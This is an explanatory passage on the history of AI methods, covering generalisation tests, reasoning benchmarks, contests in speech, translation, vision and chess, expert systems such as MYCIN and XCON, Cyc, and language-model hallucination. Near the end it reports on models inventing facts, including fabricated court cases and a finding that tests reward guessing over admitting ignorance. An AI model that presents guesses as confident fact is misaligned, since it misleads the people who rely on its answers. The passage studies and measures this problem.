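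Defenders of the method can point out that Lake and Baroni themselves warned that it does not handle forms of generalisation the network has not practised. People also got nearly a fifth of the original questions wrong, and nobody has given them the new ones, although Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect they would do better than the network. The usual defence that competent speakers also slip is weaker here, because Lake and Baroni had presented this version of the network as the one without human slips. A better defence is that the network was small and its practice narrow. If each added kind of practice widens the range of problems a network can handle, one with enough varied practice might have no limits that matter in use. The retest shows that this network lacked a general skill of combining parts, but it does not rule out that enough practice would produce one.

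Large language models are the closest thing to an experiment on that question, because their training text contains an enormous variety of tasks. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI told GPT-3 that the made-up word "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and it used the word correctly in a sentence. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues cite a later model that wrote a rhyming proof, in the style of Shakespeare, that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in its training text. They still see a gap between networks and people in combining familiar parts, but think it is smaller than it has ever been.

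### Changed numbers and longer puzzles

If a model solves a problem by applying a method, changing the names or numbers should not affect its score. In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school maths problems from a popular test into templates and generated many versions of each. Scores fell when the numbers changed, sharply for some small models and only slightly for the strongest, such as GPT-4o. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that most of the falls were no larger than chance would produce. With only 100 original questions, a model that is right 95% of the time will typically score about two points above or below that.

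Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered accuracy much more, by as much as 65 percentage points. In one problem Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of pattern matching, yet people do something similar. Around 1980 French researchers told young schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, and most of the children calculated an answer.

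The dispute then turned to reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested these models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which n discs need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size. They failed at the same size even when the prompt gave them the correct procedure.

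Alex Lawsen replied within days, listing Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that a list of every move could be longer than the models were allowed to write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. Models that had failed to list the moves for a large tower could write a short program that prints them.

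A follow-up by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues supported parts of both positions. Once they removed the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight discs, which takes 255 moves, even when they could give the answer in stages.

Small error rates explain a good deal of such collapses. A solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right will finish a ten-disc tower, which takes 1,023 moves, only about 36% of the time, but it will almost always finish a five-disc tower. The solver still does worse than an ordinary program, which makes no errors at any size, but a sudden collapse doesn't prove that it lacks the rule. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disc tower, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a fresh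 call of a language model, along with the current position and the strategy, and took votes among several answers. As in the SCAN experiment of 2022, people had divided the task into steps, and the model carried out each step reliably.

### A new rule for every puzzle

The models had seen the Tower of Hanoi's one rule many times. In 2019 the software engineer François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI) to test how well a system handles rules it has not seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules combine familiar ideas such as counting, symmetry and moving an object until it hits something. Chollet expected networks trained on huge amounts of data to do poorly.

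He was right for five years. GPT-3 scored zero, and in the first years the best entries were programs that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. The organisers released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and o3 scored about 3% on it. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, above the 60% average of the people the organisers tested.

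ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. People could solve all the games, but the leading models at the time scored below 1%. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people, so a system that wins but takes many more actions gets little credit. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the launch scores are a baseline and don't show what models can do in December 2026.

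These results partly support both sides. Scores on the grid puzzles no longer distinguish people from machines, which is hard to reconcile with the view that networks can only repeat patterns from their training data. But models that did well on one version at first scored near zero on the next, and a general skill at inferring rules should have carried over better.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

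The leading models no longer show most of the failures described so far. They now have no difficulty copying a final 1, using a new verb after a single example or ignoring a remark about small kiwis. They still occasionally fail on questions that look just as easy.

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues set out to measure this in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their test has 544 prompts in families of four, each family built around one simple question. One prompt shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

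The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants, these five averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. The gap between getting a family of variants right at least once and getting it right every time ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent. Marcus's network, by contrast, failed on every odd number.

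Independent errors would explain part of the fall from about 97% to 86%, because four independent tries that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed about 89% of the time. The result is close to that figure, so it gives little sign that the best models lack particular rules. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. But a symbolic program that can answer one version of a question answers every version, every time, and people need that consistency for many uses.

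Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Marcus, and Fodor and Pylyshyn before him, had expected networks to fail at applying rules to new cases, and pattern recognition was supposed to be their strength. The two abilities are hard to separate in the neon-sign question, because a model has to see the letters, count to the third in each word and attach the right colour to it, and a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which step failed. Griffiths and colleagues note that models that work with images still sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, which is the problem Smolensky's grids were designed to solve.

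## Contests between methods on the same task

A method can make odd mistakes and still outperform every other available method. Researchers from rival traditions built systems for the same tasks in speech recognition, translation, image recognition and chess, and compared their scores. In speech recognition and translation, statistical learning overtook hand-written rules years before neural networks took the lead.

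### Speech

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), began funding systems that could understand connected speech. By 1976 the systems were supposed to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than one request in ten. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, recall that a study group under Allen Newell had advised researchers to use many more sources of knowledge, from the acoustics of the signal up to the meaning of the sentence.

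Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, followed this advice closely. Separate modules for syllables, words and grammar wrote hypotheses to a shared "blackboard", where other modules could check or extend them. Harpy, from the same university, was simpler. A program combined the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and rules about how neighbouring words run together into one network of 15,000 nodes beforehand. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence. Harpy searched for the path that best matched the sounds, following many paths at once and dropping those that matched much worse than the best one so far.

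| System | Words that could come next, on average | Requests misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 33 | 9% | 85 |
| SDC | 105 | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM | 196 | 56% | 500 |

Only Harpy and Hearsay-II had the same task and test sentences, and the other two systems had harder grammars. Harpy clearly met the goals and used the least computing power. People had written most of its knowledge by hand, although *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976) describes semi-automatic methods for learning pronunciations and sound patterns from recordings. Because its network was quick to search, Harpy could keep unpromising paths for longer than Hearsay-II, so it was less likely to discard the right one.

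Harpy's network came from an earlier system, Dragon, which attached a probability to each step from one node to the next. Harpy's designer left these probabilities out. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the programme's recognisers in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), but Dragon was not among the systems scored in 1976. IBM sent people to the programme's meetings but did not compete.

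IBM's method chose the word sequence W that makes P(A|W) × P(W) as large as possible, where A is the recorded sound. P(A|W) is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W. For example, "I have two dogs" and "I have too dogs" sound identical, so P(A|W) is the same for both. IBM estimated P(W) by counting triples of words in a large body of text. If "I have two" occurs thirty times and "I have too" once, the system rates "two" as thirty times as likely as "too" after "I have", without any rule about where "too" can appear. A triple that never occurred in the text would get a probability of zero, so IBM mixed in the frequencies of pairs and single words.

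IBM and Dragon modelled the sounds with hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of hidden states. Each state produces certain sounds with certain probabilities, and the next state depends only on the current one. Linguists objected, correctly, that no such chain can generate exactly the sentences of English, but a recogniser only needs probabilities good enough to pick the more likely of two sentences. By 1984 IBM's system could transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary if the speaker paused between words. Sphinx-II, a statistical system from Carnegie Mellon, was the most accurate in DARPA's 1992 evaluation.

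The winners did not consider themselves connectionists or even AI researchers. According to *Between the Booms*, a history of AI in the 1990s, IBM did not classify Jelinek's work as AI.

Neural networks took over one part of these systems around 2010. Until then, recognisers had used mixtures of bell curves to judge how well a short slice of sound matched each hidden state. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft gave this job to a deep network but kept the hidden Markov model. When they trained both versions on the same 309 hours of telephone conversation, the network cut the share of words wrong from 27.4% to 18.5%. A 2012 review by Hinton and researchers from several companies reported that the older method reached 18.6% when trained on 2,000 hours of speech, more than six times as much.

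### Translation

Early translation programs relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, and the company Systran sold the best known of them. In the late 1980s Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and others in Jelinek's group applied their speech recognition formula to translation. Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Twenty Years of Bitext*, recall that they began while Jelinek was on holiday. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both French and English, although nobody on the project spoke French.

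Their program had to work out which words translate which. Suppose the data contain two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first the program splits the credit for each French word equally between the two English words in its pair. "The" gets one full credit for "la" and half a credit each for "maison" and "fleur", so the estimated chance that "the" translates as "maison" is a quarter. "House" gets half a credit each for "la" and "maison", so its estimated chance is a half. In the next round "house" therefore gets two-thirds of the credit for "maison". Many rounds over many sentences sharpen these estimates, and the program then uses a model of English to choose among the possible translations.

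An anonymous reviewer of IBM's 1988 paper on statistical translation wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science", but the conference accepted the paper. IBM's system, Candide (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994, *The Candide System for Machine Translation*), at first beat the rule-based system Systran only on fluency. In a 1993 US government evaluation of translations from French, judges gave Candide 0.58 out of 1 for fluency against Systran's 0.54, but 0.67 against 0.74 for conveying the meaning. Human translators scored above 0.8.

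Candide also contained much linguistics by then. Mercer had put the forms of 12,000 French verbs into the system, and the team had added dictionaries, lists of names and rules that rearranged questions and verb phrases before the statistical stage. Brown and Mercer did not see themselves as opponents of linguistics. Brown said that at the start they "didn't know any linguistics" and were happy to use whatever improved the results.

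Statistical systems improved as more text became available, and in 2007 Google replaced Systran's rule-based system in its translation service with a statistical system of its own. The automatic scores of the time exaggerated the advantage of statistical systems because they counted the word sequences a translation shared with a human one, and statistical systems learn to produce such sequences. In 2006, Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that these scores rated Systran much lower than human judges did.

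In 2016, neural networks beat statistical systems at translation in tests with human judges. Google's researchers had people rate translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the statistical system averaged 3.69, the neural one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the neural system closed about 60% of the gap between the statistical system and human translators. From French to English it closed 83%. Google's two systems differed in more than method, because the company could spend heavily on either. The field's annual contest was a fairer test, since one of its categories allowed only the supplied training text. In that category, neural systems from the University of Edinburgh came first or tied for first in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model not built specially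 for translation, came first in nine of the contest's eleven language pairs.

### Images

The ImageNet contest of 2012 gave each team about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each new photograph and scored an error if none was right. These are the official results from ImageNet (2012) for the best entries of the three leading teams in the main task:

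| Team | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision (Toronto) | deep network, with extra training images | 15.3% |
| SuperVision (Toronto) | deep network, supplied images only | 16.4% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | hand-designed features, trained classifiers | 26.2% |
| Oxford | hand-designed features, trained classifiers | 27.0% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built SuperVision. Trained only on the supplied images, it made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up. The runner-up beat third place by less than one percentage point. According to ImageNet (2013), the network beat the Tokyo system on nearly every category of image, so a few easy categories do not explain its lead.

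The contest compared two kinds of learning, since no team entered a system of logical rules. The Tokyo system summarised small patches of each photograph using measures that people had designed, such as the directions in which brightness changes, and learned how to weigh them. SuperVision left more to the data, taking in the raw colour values and learning the measures as well. Its design still included some human knowledge. Its five convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere.

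Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, quote a vision researcher's recollection of the announcement. The losing teams "weren't exactly formal logic people", but they thought a researcher should understand and be able to justify each step of a method. Someone asked Yann LeCun, who had built convolutional networks since the 1980s, whether the new ones were fundamentally different. He said they were the same. There were now more labelled photographs and faster graphics chips, two of which had trained SuperVision's 60 million weights in about a week.

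### Chess

In 1957, Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, when it defeated Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. It examined up to 200 million positions a second on special chips. It evaluated a position by adding up scores for about 8,000 features, such as king safety, which its designers had chosen with help from grandmasters.

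Deep Blue's search came from the symbolic tradition. If a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and one reply to another move would win its queen, it can reject the second move without looking at the other replies, because the opponent already has a good enough answer. Newell, Shaw and Simon used a form of this cut-off in a chess program of 1958. With 35 legal moves per position, looking six moves ahead, three for each side, leads to about 1.8 billion final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, the cut-offs leave fewer than 86,000. Good guesses about which moves to try first can therefore make the search much smaller, as Newell and Simon had argued about search in general.

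AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, replaced the hand-written evaluation of positions with a learned one. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess and no examples of human play. For each position, its network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The network learned both from 44 million games that the program played against itself. During a game, AlphaZero explored the moves that had led to good estimates so far, with a bonus for moves to which the network gave a high probability and which the search had seldom tried. In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

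The match does not isolate the value of the learned judgement, since AlphaZero ran on specialised AI chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors. A cleaner comparison came in 2020, when Stockfish's developers put a small neural network inside their existing search. The network's inputs record where each piece stands in relation to a king. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the program can adjust its previous sums instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. The developers said that the new version would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games against the old one as it lost. They had trained the first network on positions that the old Stockfish had scored using its hand-written evaluation. They removed the last of that evaluation in 2024.

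Networks can also play well without search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on ten million games in which Stockfish had scored every legal move. The transformer scores each legal move once and plays the best. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. But it was weaker than Stockfish limited to a twentieth of a second per move, and its training data came from Stockfish's search. The strongest chess programs still search. They now learn how to judge positions instead of relying on rules written by people, but the rules of the game and the search method are still programmed explicitly.

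### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from these contests that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computing power keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first but later limits progress. A method that can use far more computation then overtakes it. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

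Sutton argues against hand-coding knowledge of a subject, which engineers can do in a network as well as in a set of rules. He recommends both search, the main tool of the symbolic programme, and learning from examples, that of the connectionists, so his lesson does not favour connectionism over symbolic AI.

Sutton oversimplifies some of the history. He describes the ARPA speech programme of the 1970s as a contest that statistical methods won, but Harpy won it with a hand-written grammar and less computation than its rivals. Statistical methods won in the following decade. He also credits Deep Blue's win to "massive, deep search", leaving out its 8,000 features. Other evidence fits his argument well. Jelinek's group found that more sophisticated models of English did better than word triples, but thought the added complexity hardly worthwhile once the internet supplied enormous amounts of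 text. At the 2013 workshop where Brown and Mercer spoke, the linguist Philip Resnik called it depressing to work on an idea for a year and then get a bigger gain by doubling the training text.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week. He argued that people still supplied knowledge, but now did so through the design of convolutional layers and the choice and labelling of data. He also objected that a method should be judged on everything it uses, including energy and human labour. Shimon Whiteson, who studies learning by trial and error, argued that the history of AI is one of finding the right knowledge to build in, by trying many ideas and discarding most of them. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued that computation cannot replace missing data, so a good model of the problem still helps in fields with little data.

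In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a transformer without convolutional layers on images, so it had to learn almost everything about the layout of pictures. Trained on the contest's 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. Trained first on 300 million images, it beat the best of them. These results support Sutton, because built-in knowledge helped only when data were scarce. They also support Welling, because most tasks do not come with 300 million examples. In 2023 other Google researchers gave convolutional networks a comparable amount of computation and got similar accuracy, so the built-in knowledge had not held them back.

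A contest can therefore establish which method performs best with the data and computing power its entrants have. The transformer of 2020 would probably have lost to SuperVision's descendants on the data of 2012. In speech recognition, the bell-curve method lost to the network when both were trained on 309 hours of speech, but it could match that network's score when trained on 2,000 hours. Sutton's claim is hard to refute because it is about the long run, so any success of built-in knowledge can be answered by asking for more time.

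Language models only partly fit Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from text that people wrote, which is full of human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that they were a clear example of the lesson and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### Winning without resembling people

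Sutton reports that many chess researchers dismissed Deep Blue's victory because people do not play chess the way it did. This was a weak criticism of the engineering but correct about psychology, since a master considers perhaps a hundred positions before a move and Deep Blue considered billions. Psychologists learned almost nothing from its win about how Kasparov chose his moves.

A network's win in image recognition calls for the same caution, even though networks were inspired by the brain. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and surface disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and asked people and networks what they showed. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, people went by shape 96% of the time. The network design that had won in 2012 did so 43% of the time, and a more accurate design from 2015 only 22%. When Geirhos and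 colleagues retrained the 2015 design on pictures redone in the styles of paintings, it went by shape 81% of the time. The original training pictures had let networks succeed by relying on surfaces, and no one could tell this from the contest's score.

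## Systems put to work outside the laboratory

A contest score also doesn't measure how a system does once people depend on it, when someone has to keep it up to date and users give it cases its builders never expected. Expert systems were the first AI programs to face these problems on a large scale.

### A rule from MYCIN

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, translates one of its rules into English. Slightly simplified, it runs:

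if the organism has not been identified for certain, and it is Gram-negative (a result of a staining test), and it is rod-shaped, and it is aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that an expert attached to the rule. It measures how much the expert's belief in the conclusion increases when the conditions are known to hold. A positive factor is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)), where h is the conclusion and e the evidence. If the evidence raises the probability of the conclusion from 0.2 to 0.84, the factor is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8.

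If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5, it removes half of the remaining 0.2 of doubt and raises the total from 0.8 to 0.9. Two rules with factors of 0.1 give only 0.19, and MYCIN ignored any conclusion that did not exceed 0.2. The method can overstate certainty when many rules apply at once, since ten rules with factors of 0.3 give 0.97. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their 1984 book, MYCIN's builders conceded that the factors were rules of thumb with no sound basis in probability theory. They also found that precision hardly mattered, because experts needed only four or five degrees of strength.

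MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To find out whether an organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, it looked up the rules with that conclusion, took their conditions as new goals, and asked the doctor for facts such as the result of the stain. If the doctor typed "WHY" in reply to a question, the program showed the rule that had prompted it. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

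### Ten cases of meningitis

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed drugs for these cases, using the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions, along with the treatment the patients had received. The specialists did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

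| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Five Stanford specialists, on average | 55.5% | 2 of 50 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN beat the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases is a small sample, but the result does support the claim that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as specialists did. It also avoided overprescribing, whereas the hospital's doctors had given two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed at most one. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get approval from a majority of the raters, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and most of the raters who objected wanted two drugs.

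The researchers had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. A consultation required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the same building. The program ran only on expensive machines that hospitals did not have, and it covered too few diseases to justify the cost. Government health agencies wanted a finished product, while the agencies that paid for AI research would not pay for the medical side. The only doctors the team saw every day worked at a teaching hospital and did not want the help. The researchers had believed that a program that performed well on an important problem would come into use, and they later called this naive. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it would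 have saved little time.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Checking orders for VAX computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) suited an expert system better. Customers chose the parts from a long list, and some orders included incompatible parts or lacked an essential one. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, and DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program, first called R1 and later XCON, that corrected each order and drew diagrams of how the parts, about 90 in a typical system, fitted together. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981), DEC's manufacturing staff had used it regularly since January 1980.

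*Configuration with R1/XCon*, a university course page, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook gives a figure of $40 million for the same year. The difference between these estimates suggests how rough they are. But DEC relied on the program for years and kept paying to extend it, which is better evidence of its value than either estimate.

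XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it from Carnegie Mellon in 1980. Polit, who worked at DEC, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that the engineers who were to maintain it did not know its programming language, and that most knew little about AI. They needed about a year, and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. DEC then set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train more people. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

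The work of maintaining XCON grew with the program. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had reached 6,200 rules, of which about half changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. DEC kept adding new products, and each one could affect rules written for the old ones. XCON still worked well, but it had become so hard to change that DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, and started to rewrite the program in it.

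### Getting knowledge out of experts

MYCIN's builders described knowledge acquisition as the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. Experts could not simply dictate what they knew. Their first rules were often too general, and they noticed the mistakes only when they saw the program go wrong on a particular patient. When different experts used different concepts, no tool could reconcile them, so the team appointed one person to keep the rules consistent. The team considered having a program read medical journals, but preparing the articles for it would have taken as much thought as writing the rules. The team also needed a knowledge engineer, the programmer who interviews the expert and writes the rules, because experts had less time to spare as the subject grew more complex.

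Even a correct rule could leave out the reason behind it. William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach students, discussed one that forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the rule does not mention this. A doctor who knows the reason would still give tetracycline to a child who might otherwise die, while a program that has only the rule cannot make the exception. The teaching program did not work as hoped, because students could not understand the rules without the medical knowledge behind them.

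John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, exposed a different gap by telling MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient. The program accepted this because, although it had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, it had none connecting amniotic fluid with pregnancy. Researchers call this weakness brittleness, meaning that a system performs well within its subject but fails without warning just outside it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that such programs concentrate on a single task and often do not specify where their knowledge ends.

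### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that brittleness came from a lack of common sense. His example was a skin-disease program that would diagnose measles if given a description of a rusty car. In 1984, at a research consortium in Texas, he began Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that people leave unstated, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. Once Cyc contained the fact that only pregnant women have amniotic fluid, any program that used it could reject McCarthy's patient. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

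Cyc stores its assertions in a language based on logic. Because common-sense statements often conflict, it divides them into contexts, so that vampires can exist in the context of *Dracula* but not in biology. General logical inference was far too slow over so much knowledge, as the theorems on expressive languages suggest. Lenat's company, Cycorp, therefore added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each for a narrow kind of question.

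The researcher Yuxi Liu estimated in a 2025 history of the project that it had used about $200 million and 2,000 person-years and produced some 30 million assertions. It had not become the general reasoner Lenat wanted, and it missed the dates he had set. Cycorp survived and found customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to turn researchers' questions about heart patients into database searches. Liu concluded that Cycorp's known commercial successes resembled ordinary expert systems and data services, and found no evidence that the store of common sense had given it an advantage over competitors.

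Lenat defended Cyc until he died in 2023. In a paper that year, he and Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could show every step behind a conclusion, which language models could not do. They proposed combining the two, with a language model supplying fluent text and breadth and Cyc checking its claims. Outsiders have had little chance to test this defence. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to explicit knowledge, pointed out that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. Cyc's failure to take off is strong evidence against entering common sense by hand on any budget that anyone has been willing to fund, but it does not show that a mind could do without such knowledge.

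### Where explicit symbols stayed

According to *Between the Booms*, companies in the 1990s went on writing the same kinds of rules under the name "business logic", and rules also became central to network security. Database companies built rule processing into their products. But the most widespread symbolic systems come mostly from outside AI:

- **Compilers** translate programs into machine instructions according to an exact grammar. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to compilers for the C language and found more than 325 unknown bugs. CompCert, a compiler whose designers had proved most of its steps correct with a proof checker, had no errors in the proved parts, although the team spent about six processor-years looking for some.
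- **Relational databases**, which Edgar Codd of IBM based on logic in 1970, answer questions by combining tables. To find Colin's grandparents, a database looks up his parents in a table of parents and then looks up theirs in the same table.
- **Constraint solvers** find values that satisfy a set of conditions, or prove that there are none. Amazon uses them to check whether customers' security settings would let strangers read their data, and in 2022 its engineers reported running a billion such checks a day.
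- **Planners** choose sequences of actions. NASA staff used one, MAPGEN, to help plan each day's work for the two rovers that landed on Mars in 2004.
- **Proof checkers** confirm that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Engineers have used them on an operating-system kernel as well as on CompCert.

Systems such as compilers avoid brittleness because people have defined their subjects completely. A compiler can reject anything outside its grammar and leave the programmer to fix it, but a doctor still has to treat a patient whose case doesn't fit the rules. The success of these systems supports the claim that explicit rules are the best tool wherever someone can state the problem exactly. It is weak evidence for Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which was about general intelligence.

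### From cheques to language models

Networks also entered daily use through a narrow task. Researchers at Bell Labs had trained networks on handwritten postcodes from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the company NCR built their digit reader into its commercial cheque-reading machines. Yann LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that the system read several million cheques a day. In a test on 646 business cheques, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17% for a person to read. Banks considered such a machine worth buying if it could read half of all cheques with no more than 1% errors. The network learned the shapes of digits from examples, so nobody had to write rules describing them, and this avoided the knowledge bottleneck. It could also reject uncertain cases, which MYCIN could not do with its male patient.

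More than a billion people now use language models, which get their knowledge from text rather than from interviews with experts. The models answer questions on a far wider range of subjects than expert systems or Cyc could, but they sometimes invent the answer. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with material invented by AI.

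Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explained in 2025 why this happens. A network trained to predict text can learn spelling because it follows regular patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained only to predict that text should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Further training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for that, while a guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point. On a set of short factual questions, they reported that OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong, while a small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong.

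Measured rates of invention depend heavily on what the test asks:

- On difficult factual questions without web access, the research firm Artificial Analysis found in November 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers of the models it tested, 53%. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 88% of the time. For its successor of February 2026 the figure was 50%.
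- On ordinary ChatGPT requests with web search, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that 4.8% of GPT-5's answers contained a major factual error when the model reasoned first, compared with 22% for the earlier model o3.
- On questions about the news, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged in 2025 that 20% of the answers from four popular assistants had major problems of accuracy.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the trend is downward, but no developer has eliminated invented facts.

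Models can also give different answers to the same question. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a Chinese model, Qwen, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most probable next token. They got 80 different answers, because the server processed each request alongside a varying number of others, which changed the rounding in its calculations. After they rewrote the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. So part of the inconsistency comes from the engineering. It is more serious when a model answers some versions of a question correctly but gets close variants wrong. Even the best models lost points when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right on every variant and every try.

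Marcus had foreseen something like the invented facts. In *The Algebraic Mind* he argued that a network without a separate record for each individual would confuse one person with similar ones. After learning that someone's aunt had won the lottery, it might wrongly attribute a win to other women. The same tendency was an advantage in Hinton's family network, where what the network learned about Colin carried over to his sister Charlotte. Marcus was right about the kind of error but overestimated its extent, since large models correctly recall facts about a great many individuals. Expert systems did not invent court cases, but they could also produce confident wrong answers, as the example of the male patient showed.

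### Coding agents

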